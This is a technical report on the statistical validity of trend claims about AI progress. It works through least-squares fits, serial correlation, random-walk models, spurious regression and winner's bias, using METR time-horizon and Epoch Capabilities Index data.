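# Statistical validity of trend claims about AI progress

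## What a trend claim about AI consists of

A trend claim is a statement that a quantity is changing at some rate, or that the rate has changed. In AI, these quantities include the difficulty of tasks the best systems can do, the computation used to train them, the price of using them, the number of accidents involving them and the share of firms using them. Most such claims rest on a straight line fitted to a few dozen points or fewer. People then extend the line years ahead, so forecasts, investments and policies depend on whether the data support the rate it implies.

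The best-known example comes from METR, a research non-profit that estimates a model's 50% time horizon from its passes and failures on a suite of software tasks. The horizon is how long skilled humans take on tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), a re-estimate on an enlarged suite of 228 tasks, gives three figures for the horizon's doubling time in what is nominally one series, each calculated from a different starting release date.

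| Series begins | Doubling time | METR's interval | Growth per year | 320 minutes becomes, a year later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196.5 days | none | 3.6-fold | 19 hours |
| 2023 | 130.8 days | 107 to 161 days | 6.9-fold | 37 hours |
| 2024 | 88.6 days | none | 17-fold | 93 hours |

The last two columns are calculated. The 320 minutes are METR's January estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. Waiting a year will not settle which row was right, at least not with the same tasks, because all three projections are above 16 hours, and METR warns on its running results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above that length are unreliable.

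People make three kinds of claims from a table like this. An existence claim is that there is a trend, for example that horizons are getting longer. A rate claim gives the trend's speed, such as a doubling every seven months. A change claim is that the rate differs between periods, for example that progress since 2024 has been more than twice as fast as over the whole period since 2019. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (METR, 2025) makes all three in one sentence of its abstract, which reports exponential growth, a doubling about every seven months since 2019, and a trend that "may have accelerated in 2024".

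Moving the starting date from 2023 to 2024 multiplies the annual growth in METR's table by 2.5. The table's rows are not independent evidence, because every model in the 2024 row is also in the other two. *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, used the January figures to claim tenfold growth a year. It concedes that METR's earlier hint of a speed-up rested on only six data points. The post gives a doubling time of about four months for models of 2024 and 2025, and three months for models of 2025 alone. In METR's table, those values belong to series that begin in 2023 and 2024. The post's labels may be off by a year, or it may use different fitting windows.

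### Fitting the line

Four models from the January table serve as an example: Claude 3.7 Sonnet (60 minutes), o3 (121), GPT-5 (214) and Claude Opus 4.5 (320). They came out on days 0, 51, 164 and 273, counting from the first release. The dates come from *AI capabilities progress has sped up* by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends.

A logarithmic scale turns equal ratios into equal distances. With logarithms to base 2, each doubling is an increase of 1, and the four horizons become 5.91, 6.92, 7.74 and 8.32. Steady exponential growth appears as a straight line, *y* = *a* + *bt*. The slope *b* is the number of doublings per day, and the doubling time is 1/*b*.

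A residual is the vertical distance from a point to the line. Ordinary least squares (OLS) chooses the line that makes the sum of the squared residuals as small as possible, which gives

$$b = \frac{\sum (t_i-\bar t)(y_i-\bar y)}{\sum (t_i-\bar t)^2} = \frac{369.9}{44{,}490} = 0.0083$$

doublings a day, or a doubling time of 120 days. The residuals are −0.30, +0.29, +0.17 and −0.16. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, lies 0.30 doublings below the line, so its horizon is about 19% shorter than the fitted value.

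The standard error of the slope is the typical distance between the estimate and the true slope if one could draw the data again:

$$SE(b) = \frac{s}{\sqrt{\sum (t_i-\bar t)^2}}, \qquad s^2 = \frac{\sum \text{residual}^2}{n-2}$$

Here *s* is 0.34 doublings and the standard error is 0.0016. A 95% confidence interval is a range built by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repetitions. With many points, it extends about two standard errors either side of the estimate. With only four points and two fitted parameters, *a* and *b*, it extends 4.3 standard errors either side. The interval for the slope is therefore 0.0015 to 0.0152, which corresponds to doubling times of 687 days to 66 days.

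A fit is usually also reported with a p-value and an R-squared. The p-value is the probability of a slope at least this far from zero if the true slope were zero. Here it is 0.035, below the usual threshold of 0.05. R-squared is the share of the variation in *y* that the line accounts for, here 0.93. So a fit can look excellent and be statistically significant while still being compatible with both a doubling every two months and a doubling every 23 months.

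The last point of a short series also strongly affects the slope. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its fitting method. The correction cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). If Claude Opus 4.5's horizon fell by the full 20% and nothing else changed, the doubling time in the example would rise from 120 to 138 days.

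METR's own interval of 107 to 161 days covers a different kind of uncertainty. It comes from a bootstrap, which refits the trend line many times to data resampled from the original. METR resamples task families, tasks and runs, so the interval accounts for chance in which tasks are in the suite, but not for chance in which models companies released or for the scatter of the models around the line.

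### How much data each claim needs

An existence claim is easy to support. Epoch AI's copy of METR's older time-horizon estimates runs from 0.04 minutes for GPT-2 in 2019 to 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, roughly thirteen doublings, and no plausible measurement error could undo that. A later METR note by one of the 2025 paper's main authors argues that it hardly matters whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds, since the slope comes out much the same. That is plainly right for the existence claim, but the difference matters a little for the rate. A line through the two end points alone gives a doubling time of 147 days if the horizon was half a second and 177 days if it was three seconds, though the models in between would reduce the difference in a full fit.

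A claim that a trend has changed needs far more data than a claim about a single slope. If *n* points lie evenly over a span *T*, with independent errors of size σ, the sum under the root in the standard error formula is about *nT*²/12, so the standard error of the slope is roughly σ√12 / (*T*√*n*). Fitting each half of the series separately halves both the span and the number of points, so the standard error of each slope is 2√2, or about 2.8, times as large. The difference between the two slopes combines both errors, so its standard error is four times that of the single slope.

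If a trend's slope is ten standard errors from zero, the trend itself is not in doubt. But if the pace rose by half between the first period and the second, the difference would be only one standard error from zero, well within chance. Even if the pace doubled, the difference would be only 1.7 standard errors from zero. Estimating the difference as precisely as the overall slope, over the same span, would take sixteen times as many points.

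The order is not perfectly strict, though. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) finds strong evidence of a speed-up in three of four capability measures, but several different accelerating curves fit about equally well, and it could not pin down a growth rate. It can be easier to show that a single straight line no longer fits than to identify the curve that has replaced it, which is needed to project the trend forward.

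### The series and who produces them

METR's time horizons covered 14 models in January 2026, 11 of which had set a record on release. The fit since 2019 also uses three older models from the previous suite. Poleg's *Data Dashboard* counts 26 models with data up to April 2026. It gives METR's fitted doubling times as about 188 days overall and 129 days since 2023, so the first two rows of the table have held up fairly well.

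The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is Epoch AI's single score per model. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*. They assume that each model has one capability number and each benchmark (a standardised test) has one difficulty, and they estimate both together from around 40 benchmarks and 200 models. The zero of the scale is arbitrary, so a doubling time for the ECI would be meaningless, and its trends are given in points per year. Epoch AI fits these trends to far fewer models than the index contains. Its analysis of data to December 2025 starts from 149 models and fits a line to the 17 that scored higher than every earlier model. In data to September 2026, Epoch AI fits one line to 13 record-setting reasoning models (models that generate intermediate reasoning before they answer) and another to 10 earlier record-setting models that do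 not reason this way.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Developers seldom publish it, so Epoch AI estimates most values. Of the 33 models in Epoch AI's copy of METR's older data, 15 have a compute figure, and the 90% interval for GPT-4's compute spans a factor of five. A price series tracks the lowest price at which anyone sells a given level of performance. The prices come from developers' price lists, and each new low adds one point to the series.

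Incident counts come from public catalogues such as the AI Incident Database, which collect reports of harm and near-harm, mostly from the press. Analysts usually total the incidents by year, so ten years of records give ten data points, no matter how many incidents were recorded.

Statistical offices, consultancies and academics run adoption surveys, which ask samples of firms or workers whether they use AI. A yearly survey adds one data point a year, while the US Census Bureau's survey of firms, run every two weeks, adds about 26, each very similar to the one before.

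### What the standard error takes for granted

The usual standard error is correct if the errors are independent and have constant variance, the true relation has the form of the fitted curve, and points entered the dataset without regard to their values. All four conditions are doubtful for AI data series.

Successive models share training data, methods and often a developer, so when one model is above the trend line, the models released just before and after it tend to be above it too. This serial correlation usually makes the estimated standard error of the trend too small.

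In the two main series, variance changes in opposite directions, increasing for newer models in METR's and decreasing in the ECI. In METR's January table, the upper bound is 1.8 times the estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 2.3 times for Claude Opus 4.5, because few tasks are hard enough to test the newest models. In the ECI, GPT-4's 90% interval is 9.3 points wide, while the interval for o1, released 21 months later, is 2.8 points wide.

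METR compared exponential, linear and hyperbolic fits on models up to March 2025 and found that the exponential fit much the best. It set aside the S-shaped logistic curve because growth had shown no sign of slowing, and the early part of such a curve looks exponential anyway. A subtler problem is that the vertical axis measures task length in human time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that, for tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes, human time barely predicts how hard a task is for an AI. Moving from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are the same distance on the logarithmic scale. They do not dispute the exponential growth. But in Epoch AI's copy of METR's older estimates, the models that set records between June and October 2024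 had horizons of 19 to 30 minutes, within the easy range, and o1 had passed it by December, at 39 minutes. Some of the fast pace since 2024 may therefore come from models crossing that range.

In choosing data points for its January re-estimate, METR left out some models that had been far from the frontier at release and fitted its trend lines to the record-setting models among the rest. It also warns readers not to treat its list as a complete record of the most capable models. In May 2026, for example, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 had no published time horizon.

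### Why a high R-squared proves little

The p-value of a fitted trend tests the hypothesis that the slope is zero. Nobody believes that hypothesis about a quantity that has doubled a dozen times. A tiny p-value supports the existence claim but not the other two.

R-squared has a different weakness: it increases with the total rise in the series, even when the scatter around the line stays the same. If points typically miss the line by a factor of two, R-squared is about 0.93 for a series that climbs thirteen doublings but about 0.43 for one that climbs three. A factor of two is a large error for predicting the next model's result. The size of the residuals is more useful than R-squared, and reports of trends often omit it.

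R-squared also doesn't distinguish a steady trend from one whose slope changes. Epoch AI's line with a bend in April 2024, where the slope rises from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year, has an R-squared of 0.965. A single straight line through the same 17 points has an R-squared of about 0.94, calculated from the fit scores that Epoch AI publishes.

The trouble gets worse when both variables are measured quantities that rise over time. Econometricians call a strong fit between unrelated series *spurious regression*. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) gives an example based on Granger and Newbold, who described the problem in 1974. It generates two independent random walks, series in which each value is the last one plus a random step, and regresses one on the other. The R-squared looks good and the slope looks clearly different from zero. One symptom is a low Durbin–Watson statistic, which is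 near 2 when neighbouring residuals are unrelated and falls towards 0 as they become more alike, but Granger and Newbold showed that a regression can be spurious without it. *On spurious regressions with trending variables* (2016) traces the effect to linear trends, high serial correlation and breaks in trend, and cites earlier work in which adding a time trend to the regression did not remove it.

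AI has many candidates for such pairs. The LessWrong post notes that time horizons, the effective computation behind models and AI companies' revenue all seem to be growing about tenfold a year, and asks whether this is a coincidence or a real link. Regressing any one of them on another would give a high R-squared whether or not the link is real.

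## How serial correlation widens the uncertainty of a trend

When neighbouring errors are correlated, fitting a line to data over time can mislead in the same way as fitting one rising quantity against another. Errors for successive AI models are correlated because the models share architecture, data and staff.

Measurement also correlates the models' errors, because every model attempts the same tasks. When METR moved to its enlarged suite in January 2026, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 57% and 35%, while its estimates for all five 2025 models it reassessed rose by 7% to 55%. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, mostly because the tasks had changed. Only 5 of the suite's 31 tasks of eight hours or more have a measured human completion time. METR estimated the times for the other 26, and an error in those times would shift the results for all the newest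 models in the same direction.

### How much the standard error grows

The simplest description of such errors is first-order autocorrelation. Each error is a fraction *r* of the previous one plus fresh noise, so errors *k* steps apart have a correlation of *r* to the power *k*. Write *x* for a point's distance in time from the average date. The fitted slope misses the true slope by Σ*xe*/Σ*x*², where *e* is the error at each point, and the variance of that miss is

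$$\operatorname{Var}(b)=\frac{\sigma^2}{\left(\sum x_i^2\right)^2}\sum_i\sum_j x_i x_j\, r^{|i-j|}$$

If the errors are independent, only the terms with *i* = *j* remain, and the expression reduces to the textbook σ²/Σ*x*². Otherwise every pair of neighbours adds something. In a long series *x* barely changes from one point to the next, so the pairs *k* steps apart add about 2*r*ᵏ times the textbook amount. Summing over all distances gives

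$$\operatorname{Var}(b)\approx\frac{\sigma^2}{\sum x_i^2}\left(1+2r+2r^2+\dots\right)=\frac{\sigma^2}{\sum x_i^2}\cdot\frac{1+r}{1-r}$$

The effective sample size, the number of independent points that would carry the same information, is therefore *n*(1 − *r*)/(1 + *r*).

| Autocorrelation *r* | Slope's variance multiplied by | Standard error multiplied by | 20 points are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
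| 0.3 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 10.8 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 1.7 | 6.7 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 3 | 2.2 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 4.4 | 1.1 |

If serial correlation is ignored, a speed-up might look three standard errors from zero. At *r* = 0.5 it is only 1.7 standard errors away, below the usual threshold of about two.

These multipliers are for long series, which are rare in AI, but an exact calculation for evenly spaced points shows that they are also fairly accurate for short ones. With *r* = 0.5, the reported standard error is too small by a factor of 1.7 at both 10 and 20 points. With *r* = 0.8, the factor is 2.5 at 10 points and 2.9 at 20. The multipliers stay close in short series because two effects nearly cancel. The slope varies less than the long-series formula implies, but the fitted line also follows the correlated errors, which makes the residuals smaller than the errors.

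Collecting data more often over the same period barely reduces the uncertainty of a trend. Ten points with *r* = 0.5 are equivalent to 3.3 independent ones. Observing twice as often gives twenty points, but neighbouring points are closer together in time and their correlation rises to 0.71, so the twenty are equivalent to only 3.4. A fortnightly survey of AI use can therefore have hundreds of rounds and still provide little more information about the trend than a quarterly one over the same period.

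### Shocks that fade and shocks that last

So far the errors have been temporary, however slowly they fade. Econometricians call such a series trend-stationary, because it always returns to one fixed line. The alternative is a random walk with drift, in which each value is the previous value plus an average step plus noise:

$$\text{trend-stationary: } y_t = a + bt + e_t \qquad\qquad \text{random walk: } y_t = y_{t-1} + b + n_t$$

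After a laboratory releases a model one doubling above the trend, the best guess for next year's models is still the old line if the series is trend-stationary. If the series is a random walk, the best guess is a new line one doubling higher, because a random walk does not tend to return to its old line. Both lasting and temporary shocks are plausible in AI. Developers can keep using a better training method, so its effect should last, while a lucky run on a small set of tasks does not help predict the next model's performance.

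Forecasts depend heavily on which description is right. Stock and Watson (1988), in *Variable Trends in Economic Time Series*, drew one straight line through American output per head in the 1950s and another through the 1960s, and extended both to the 1980s. The two forecasts were far from each other and from the actual figures, which fell outside the error bands calculated by assuming a fixed line.

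It also changes what more data can do. With independent errors around a fixed line, doubling both the period and the number of points cuts the slope's standard error to about a third. For a random walk it falls only to 0.71 of its former size, and extra points within the same period do nothing for it at all. The estimated drift is the average of the steps, and in that average every intermediate value cancels:

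$$\hat b = \frac{(y_1-y_0)+(y_2-y_1)+\dots+(y_m-y_{m-1})}{m}=\frac{y_m-y_0}{m}$$

This estimator depends only on the first and last data points. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, used it to forecast the costs of 53 technologies. They preferred the random walk to the usual straight-line regression partly because its forecasts were more accurate on average, especially over short periods.

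### Trends that are not there

Ordinary significance tests often find relationships between unrelated random walks. In *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*, Granger and Newbold (1974) tested 100 pairs of unrelated walks, each 50 points long. A test with a nominal false-positive rate of 5% found a relationship in 76% of the pairs. Their calculations suggested that a coefficient should be about 11 standard errors from zero, rather than two, to count as significant. With five unrelated explanatory series instead of one, the false-positive rate was 96%.

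Unrelated series can produce spurious results even if they are not pure random walks. When Granger and Newbold added independent noise to each walk, which is closer to a benchmark score with measurement error, the rate of spurious results was still 64%. They also used a formula from Kendall for series in which shocks fade, which gives an expected R-squared of 0.47 for two unrelated series of 20 points, each with an autocorrelation of 0.9. In *Spurious regressions with stationary series*, Granger, Hyung and Jeon later confirmed by simulation that positively autocorrelated series without permanent shocks also produce spurious results, whatever the sample size.

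Regressing a random walk on time, which is closer to what trend claims do, also gives misleading results. Stock and Watson simulated 1,000 random walks with no drift, each 150 points long. A test at the 10% level rejected "no trend" in 91% of them, and the median R-squared was 0.42. Nelson and Kang (1983), in *Pitfalls in the use of Time as an Explanatory Variable in Regression*, put the R-squared at about 0.44 at any sample length, with residuals that vary only about 14% as much as the original series. The fitted line therefore appears to account for most of the movement in a series that doesn't depend on time.

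Phillips (1986), in *Understanding spurious regressions in econometrics*, proved that for two unrelated random walks, the ratio of the coefficient to its standard error grows without limit as the series lengthens, so with enough data the test always finds a relationship. Phillips also showed that the Durbin–Watson statistic goes to zero in the same circumstances, which makes a low value a useful warning.

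A random walk without drift would be very unlikely to rise thirteen doublings in six years with only small reversals, so none of this makes the growth of AI capabilities an illusion. A driftless walk is a serious possibility for quantities that have moved by a factor of two or three. Farmer and Lafond give the example of coal, whose inflation-adjusted price has fluctuated by a factor of about three over 150 years, which is still compatible with a driftless walk.

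### The same five horizons under both models

The two intervals below are this report's own calculations, not METR's. They use METR's January 2026 horizons for five models: GPT-4 (3.5 minutes, released on 14 March 2023), Claude 3.7 Sonnet (60 minutes, 24 February 2025), o3 (121 minutes, 16 April 2025), GPT-5 (214 minutes, 7 August 2025) and Claude Opus 4.5 (320 minutes, 24 November 2025).

Ordinary least squares on the base-2 logarithms gives a slope of 0.00662 doublings a day, or a doubling time of 151 days. The typical residual is 0.35 doublings, and the standard error of the slope is 0.00045. Five points leave three degrees of freedom, so the 95% interval extends 3.18 standard errors on either side of the slope. This corresponds to doubling times from 124 to 193 days.

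For a random walk, the slope depends only on the first and last models, GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The horizon rose by 6.51 doublings in the 986 days between them, which is again one doubling every 151 days. The noise is estimated from the individual steps between models. For each step, the difference between the actual rise and the rise the slope predicts is squared and divided by the number of days the step took, because a random walk's variance grows in proportion to elapsed time.

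| Step | Days | Rise in doublings | Rise expected from the drift | Share of estimated variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 713 | 4.10 | 4.71 | 5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to o3 | 51 | 1.01 | 0.34 | 92% |
| o3 to GPT-5 | 113 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 1% |
| GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.5 | 109 | 0.58 | 0.72 | 2% |

The resulting standard error is 0.0018, four times the least-squares figure. With the same data and central estimate, the interval for the doubling time runs from 81 to 1,180 days, or roughly three months to three years.

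Nearly all of that width comes from one 51-day step, and the width is probably exaggerated. Measurement error does not grow with time, so dividing by the number of days magnifies it in short steps. The same error distorts the estimated growth rate fourteen times as much over 51 days as over 713. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon was measured a little low, or o3's a little high, the random-walk calculation treats the error as a real change in the pace of AI progress. Removing Claude 3.7 Sonnet shrinks the random-walk interval to 124 to 195 days, almost the same as the least-squares interval for all five models.

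A more realistic model combines a random walk with measurement error. If each measured horizon has an independent error of 0.2 doublings, or about 15%, then choosing the random-walk noise so that prediction errors are as large as the model implies gives an interval of roughly 90 to 450 days. A measurement error of 0.35 doublings would explain all the scatter, leaving no random walk to estimate.

METR's intervals imply errors larger than that for each of the five models, between 0.37 and 0.54 doublings, which seems to favour the narrow interval. But those errors partly reflect which tasks happen to be in the suite, and all five models faced the same tasks. An error they share moves the whole line up or down, so it cannot explain why one model is above the line and the next below. Five points are too few to show how much of the scatter is permanent, so the defensible interval is somewhere between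 the two extremes.

### How forecast errors accumulate

The two models differ even more when the line extends into the future. For a random walk with drift, a forecast τ steps ahead from *m* steps of data goes wrong for two reasons: new shocks accumulate, and the estimated drift is itself off by a little, which matters more with every step. Farmer and Lafond combine them in one formula, in which *K* is the standard deviation of a single step:

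$$\text{variance of the forecast error}=K^2A,\qquad A=\tau+\frac{\tau^2}{m}$$

The first term comes from the new shocks and would remain even if we knew the drift exactly. The second comes from the error in the estimated drift. They are equal when τ = *m*, where the forecast reaches as far ahead as the data reach back. Beyond that point the second term is larger, and the forecast error grows nearly in proportion to the distance. With five steps of data, a forecast five steps ahead has a standard error of 3.2*K*, and a forecast ten steps ahead has a standard error of 5.5*K*.

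*K* also has to be estimated from the same short record. Farmer and Lafond show that this multiplies the expected squared error, measured in units of the estimated *K*, by (*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3), where *m* is the number of steps in the record. That factor is 1.1 for 20 steps, 2 for five and 3 for four.

In the five-model example, the time span of 986 days takes the place of *m*. For a year after Claude Opus 4.5, the random walk predicts a horizon of 28 hours, with a 95% interval from 1.7 to about 470 hours. Least squares predicts 27 hours, with an interval from 9 to 79. A record can't fall, so readers can discount the part of the random-walk interval below Claude Opus 4.5's own 5.3 hours, but there is no similar limit on the upper end.

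The random-walk noise in this example is plausible relative to the pace of improvement. The yearly noise is 0.45 times the yearly drift, compared with 0.48 for the cost of transistors and 0.84 for DRAM memory chips in Farmer and Lafond's data. Faster-improving technologies also tended to be noisier in that data. The AI series differs in its length, covering under three years compared with 38 for transistors.

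Steps can resemble their neighbours too. In Farmer and Lafond's second version, each step contains a fraction θ of the previous step's shock, and the variance of the forecast error becomes σ²*A*\*, where σ is the standard deviation of a fresh shock and

$$A^*=\left[(1+\theta)^2-\frac{2\theta}{m}\right]A-2\theta$$

Setting θ to zero recovers the simpler formula. A θ of 0.63 best matched their observed forecast errors. For the same *K*, this value nearly doubles the variance of long-range forecasts from long records, and it raises the variance by about 63% when *m* and τ are both five. Their direct estimates of θ from the individual series averaged only 0.25 and varied widely, even though many of those series had 15 or 20 points, more than some AI trend lines have.

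### Tests and corrections with 10 to 25 points

Unit-root tests are the standard way to tell a random walk from a trend-stationary series, but Farmer and Lafond considered most of their series much too short for them. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) had the same problem in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, which related cost to cumulative production for 51 products and technologies. They relied on rougher signs. In about half the cases the Durbin–Watson statistic was lower than the R-squared, a common warning of spurious regression, and they chose to model changes in cost instead of levels.

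The Durbin–Watson statistic is the sum of squared differences between neighbouring residuals, divided by the sum of squared residuals. It is roughly 2(1 − *r*). At 15 points, the 5% test clearly indicates positive correlation only when the statistic is below about 1.08, which corresponds to an estimated *r* near 0.46. Estimates of *r* from short series are also too low on average, by approximately (2 + 4*r*)/*n*, because the fitted line absorbs some of the correlation. At 15 points, a true value of 0.5 is estimated as about 0.23 on average. The test therefore often misses correlation strong enough to make the standard error 1.7 times too small. In the five-model example the statistic is 2.4, but with so few points this is almost no evidence that the residuals are uncorrelated.

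The Ljung–Box test pools the squared autocorrelations at several distances, which makes it even less able to detect correlation in a short series. With 15 points and five distances, the correlation between immediate neighbours would have to reach 0.78 to trigger the test on its own. Passing either test is therefore weak evidence that the errors are independent.

Newey–West standard errors widen the interval without a prior test for serial correlation. They add the estimated correlations at the first few distances to the variance formula, with weights that decline to zero. A common rule gives two distances for any series of 10 to 25 points. Even with the true correlations, using two distances would multiply the standard error by only 1.6 when *r* = 0.8 and 1.4 when *r* = 0.5, whereas the long-series formula gives 3 and 1.7. The estimated correlations are also too low, so Newey–West intervals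 in short series are nearly always too narrow.

Generalised least squares starts from a model of the correlation. In the Cochrane–Orcutt version, the analyst estimates *r* from the residuals, subtracts *r* times the previous value from each value and fits the line to what remains. This is the right procedure when *r* is known. When *r* is estimated, the same downward bias affects the procedure, and Nelson and Kang found that it only partly corrected the tendency to detect trends in random walks that have none.

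Taking *r* as exactly 1 means analysing the changes from one point to the next. Granger and Newbold recommended this for strongly correlated series, and it cut the false-alarm rate for pairs of random walks from 76% to 8%, but they warned that it is not a universal solution. If the series returns to a fixed line with independent errors, estimating the slope from the changes uses only the first and last points, which doubles the slope's standard error when there are 24 points.

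The Mann–Kendall test checks for a trend without fitting a straight line. It takes every pair of points, counts +1 if the later value is higher and −1 if it is lower, and compares the total *S* with its distribution under random ordering, which has variance *n*(*n* − 1)(2*n* + 5)/18. Outliers have little influence on the result, which is the same whether the vertical axis is linear or logarithmic. The test is usually paired with an estimate of the trend's slope, the median of the slopes between all pairs of points, which gives a doubling time of 149 days for the five METR models.

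The test still depends on independent errors, and positive correlation makes it find trends too often. Hamed and Rao's correction multiplies the variance of *S* by

$$1+\frac{2}{n(n-1)(n-2)}\sum_{k}(n-k)(n-k-1)(n-k-2)\,\rho_k$$

where ρₖ is the autocorrelation of the ranks at distance *k*, after removing the estimated trend. Analysts normally include only the autocorrelations that are statistically significant. At 15 points that means a value above about 0.5, so the correction often leaves the variance unchanged just when the series is too short to show the correlation.

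For AI, the larger problem is that the test addresses only whether a trend exists, and a series of record-setting models always passes it. Each record is higher than the last by definition, so *S* is always at its maximum. The 11 record-setting models in METR's January estimates give a p-value of about 0.00003, as would any 11 successive records picked out of pure noise.

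## Irregular release dates and series made of record-setting models

A series of record-setting models gains a point only when a laboratory releases a new best model, so the points are unevenly spaced in time. In Epoch AI's table of ECI scores, with data up to 1 September 2026, 23 models scored higher than every model from an earlier date, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, inclusive. These 23 models were released on only 18 different days.

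| Year | Record-setting models | Release dates | Same-day pairs | Highest ECI at end of period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, from March | 1 | 1 | 0 | 126.2 |
| 2024 | 7 | 6 | 1 | 142.7 |
| 2025 | 9 | 7 | 2 | 155.1 |
| 2026, to June | 6 | 4 | 2 | 162.5 |

All five pairs are OpenAI models released together, such as GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 Pro. Only three of the 23 models were released before May 2024. Two more record-setting models, one of them OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, came out in September 2026, too late for this table. Including them would make 25 models on 20 dates.

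Very small differences in score determine which models are on the list. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 misses it by 0.09 points. In another edition of the index, Epoch AI puts it 0.8 points above the previous best, which would add a sixth pair of models released on the same day, because OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex that day.

### Correlation over elapsed time

The Durbin–Watson statistic compares each residual with the one before it (lag one). This suits monthly or yearly data, where observations are evenly spaced. Neighbouring models in the ECI list are 0 to 352 days apart, so lag one does not correspond to a fixed length of time. Two models released a fortnight apart probably share most of their training methods, while two released a year apart may share few.

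The correlation should therefore depend on elapsed time. If errors fade steadily, the correlation over two successive gaps is the product of the correlations over each gap, and the only smooth function with that property is an exponential:

$$r(g) = e^{-g/s}$$

Here *g* is the gap in days and *s* is the time it takes the correlation to fall to 37%. For evenly spaced data, this is the same as first-order autocorrelation. If *s* is 100 days, the correlation is 0.85 over the 16 days between Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, 0.61 over the median gap of 49 days, and 0.03 over the 352 days between GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus.

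The formula gives a correlation of exactly 1 for two models released on the same day, which is too high because each has its own measurement error. The usual remedy is to multiply the correlation between different models by a constant below 1.

A straight line fitted to the best model on each of the 18 release dates has a Durbin–Watson statistic of 1.23, which is in the test's inconclusive range. About 80% of the numerator comes from the step from GPT-4 to Claude 3 Opus. This is the longest gap in the series, so the errors on either side of it should be the least correlated. Grouping pairs of residuals by the number of days between them is more informative.

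Uneven gaps also change the effective sample size. With *s* at 100 days, the variance of the slope is 2.5 times the textbook value, so the 18 dates are equivalent to about seven independent ones. The 100-day value is an assumption, and 18 points are too few to estimate *s* well.

### How busy periods dominate the fit

The OLS slope is a weighted average of the slopes between every pair of points, with weights equal to the squared time between them:

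$$b = \frac{\sum_{i<j}(t_j-t_i)^2\, b_{ij}}{\sum_{i<j}(t_j-t_i)^2}$$

A period with many releases contributes many pairs. The period since September 2024 makes up 54% of the ECI record's time span but contains 18 of its 23 models. Pairs within that period account for 25% of the total weight, compared with about 8% if the models had come out at an even rate. Pairs within the first 15 months, when the top score rose by only 3.8 points, account for 1.4% of the weight.

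| Fit to the ECI record, March 2023 to June 2026 | Slope, points per year | Usual standard error |
|---|---|---|
| All 23 models | 13.6 | 0.71 |
| Best model on each of 18 dates | 13.6 | 0.88 |
| Every day weighted equally, interpolating between records | 12.7 | not meaningful |

In this case, the busy period makes progress look only about 7% faster. The same-day pairs hardly change the slope, but they shrink its standard error by a fifth, even though the second model of each pair adds little information. Epoch AI uses daily interpolation as one of four ways of preparing its data, so that a busier release schedule does not look like faster progress. Interpolation corrects the weights, but it also turns 18 observations into over a thousand daily values, so the usual standard error would be far too small.

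Where releases are sparse, one isolated point can move the fitted line a long way. In the 18-date fit, GPT-4 is 9.3 points above the line and the next four models are about 4 points below it. Moving GPT-4 from the bottom to the top of its 90% interval, with the other scores fixed, lowers the slope from 14.4 to 13.1 points a year.

### Records without a trend

Since any frontier series rises, its slope has to be compared with what records would do if nothing were improving. Suppose that successive scores are independent draws from one unchanging distribution. Each of the first *n* scores is equally likely to be the highest, so the *n*th is a record with probability 1/*n*. The expected number of records is then

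$$1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\dots+\tfrac1n \approx \ln n + 0.58$$

If model scores were independent draws from the same distribution, with no trend, the expected number of records would be 2.9 among 10 models and 5.6 among 149, with a standard deviation of about 2 for the 149 models. Epoch AI's analysis of data to December 2025 found 17 records among 149 models, which is good evidence of a real upward trend.

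If scores had no trend, records would also become rarer as more models were released. After *n* models, there would be an even chance that the next record takes at least another *n* models. ECI records have instead kept coming, with a median of about seven weeks between them, though this is partly because the number of releases has grown.

The count is less convincing when compared with a random walk. A walk with no drift sets about 2√(*n*/π) records in *n* steps on average, or 14 in 149 steps, with a standard deviation of about 10, so 17 would not be unusual. The comparison is rough because the 149 models are not successive steps of one process. They come from dozens of developers, many of whom were building small models with no chance of setting a record.

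Measurement error also raises the record level. If 150 models were equally capable and their scores had independent, normally distributed errors, the highest score would on average be 2.6 standard deviations above their true level. GPT-4's 90% interval implies a standard deviation of about 2.8 points, so errors of that size would raise the record by about 7 points without any progress. The actual rise of 36 points was much larger. But the record rose only 3.8 points from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and errors typical of those models would raise the highest score among five equally capable models by about 2.5 points.

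### Why the winner's score is too high

A model can set a record because it is better or because its measurement was lucky, so record-setting scores are biased upward. With two equally capable models, the higher score is too high by an average of 0.56 standard deviations of the measurement error, and with five, by 1.16. Selection also removes unlucky scores, which skews the errors in a frontier series, while the usual confidence intervals for a fitted line assume symmetric errors.

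In Epoch AI's data to December 2025, Gemini 3 Pro held the record with 153.99 points, and GPT-5.2, released three weeks later, scored 152.03. By September 2026, re-estimation had lowered Gemini 3 Pro's score to 153.06 and raised GPT-5.2's to 153.31, so GPT-5.2 now counted as having set a record. One such reversal is weak evidence, but it is the pattern winner's bias would produce.

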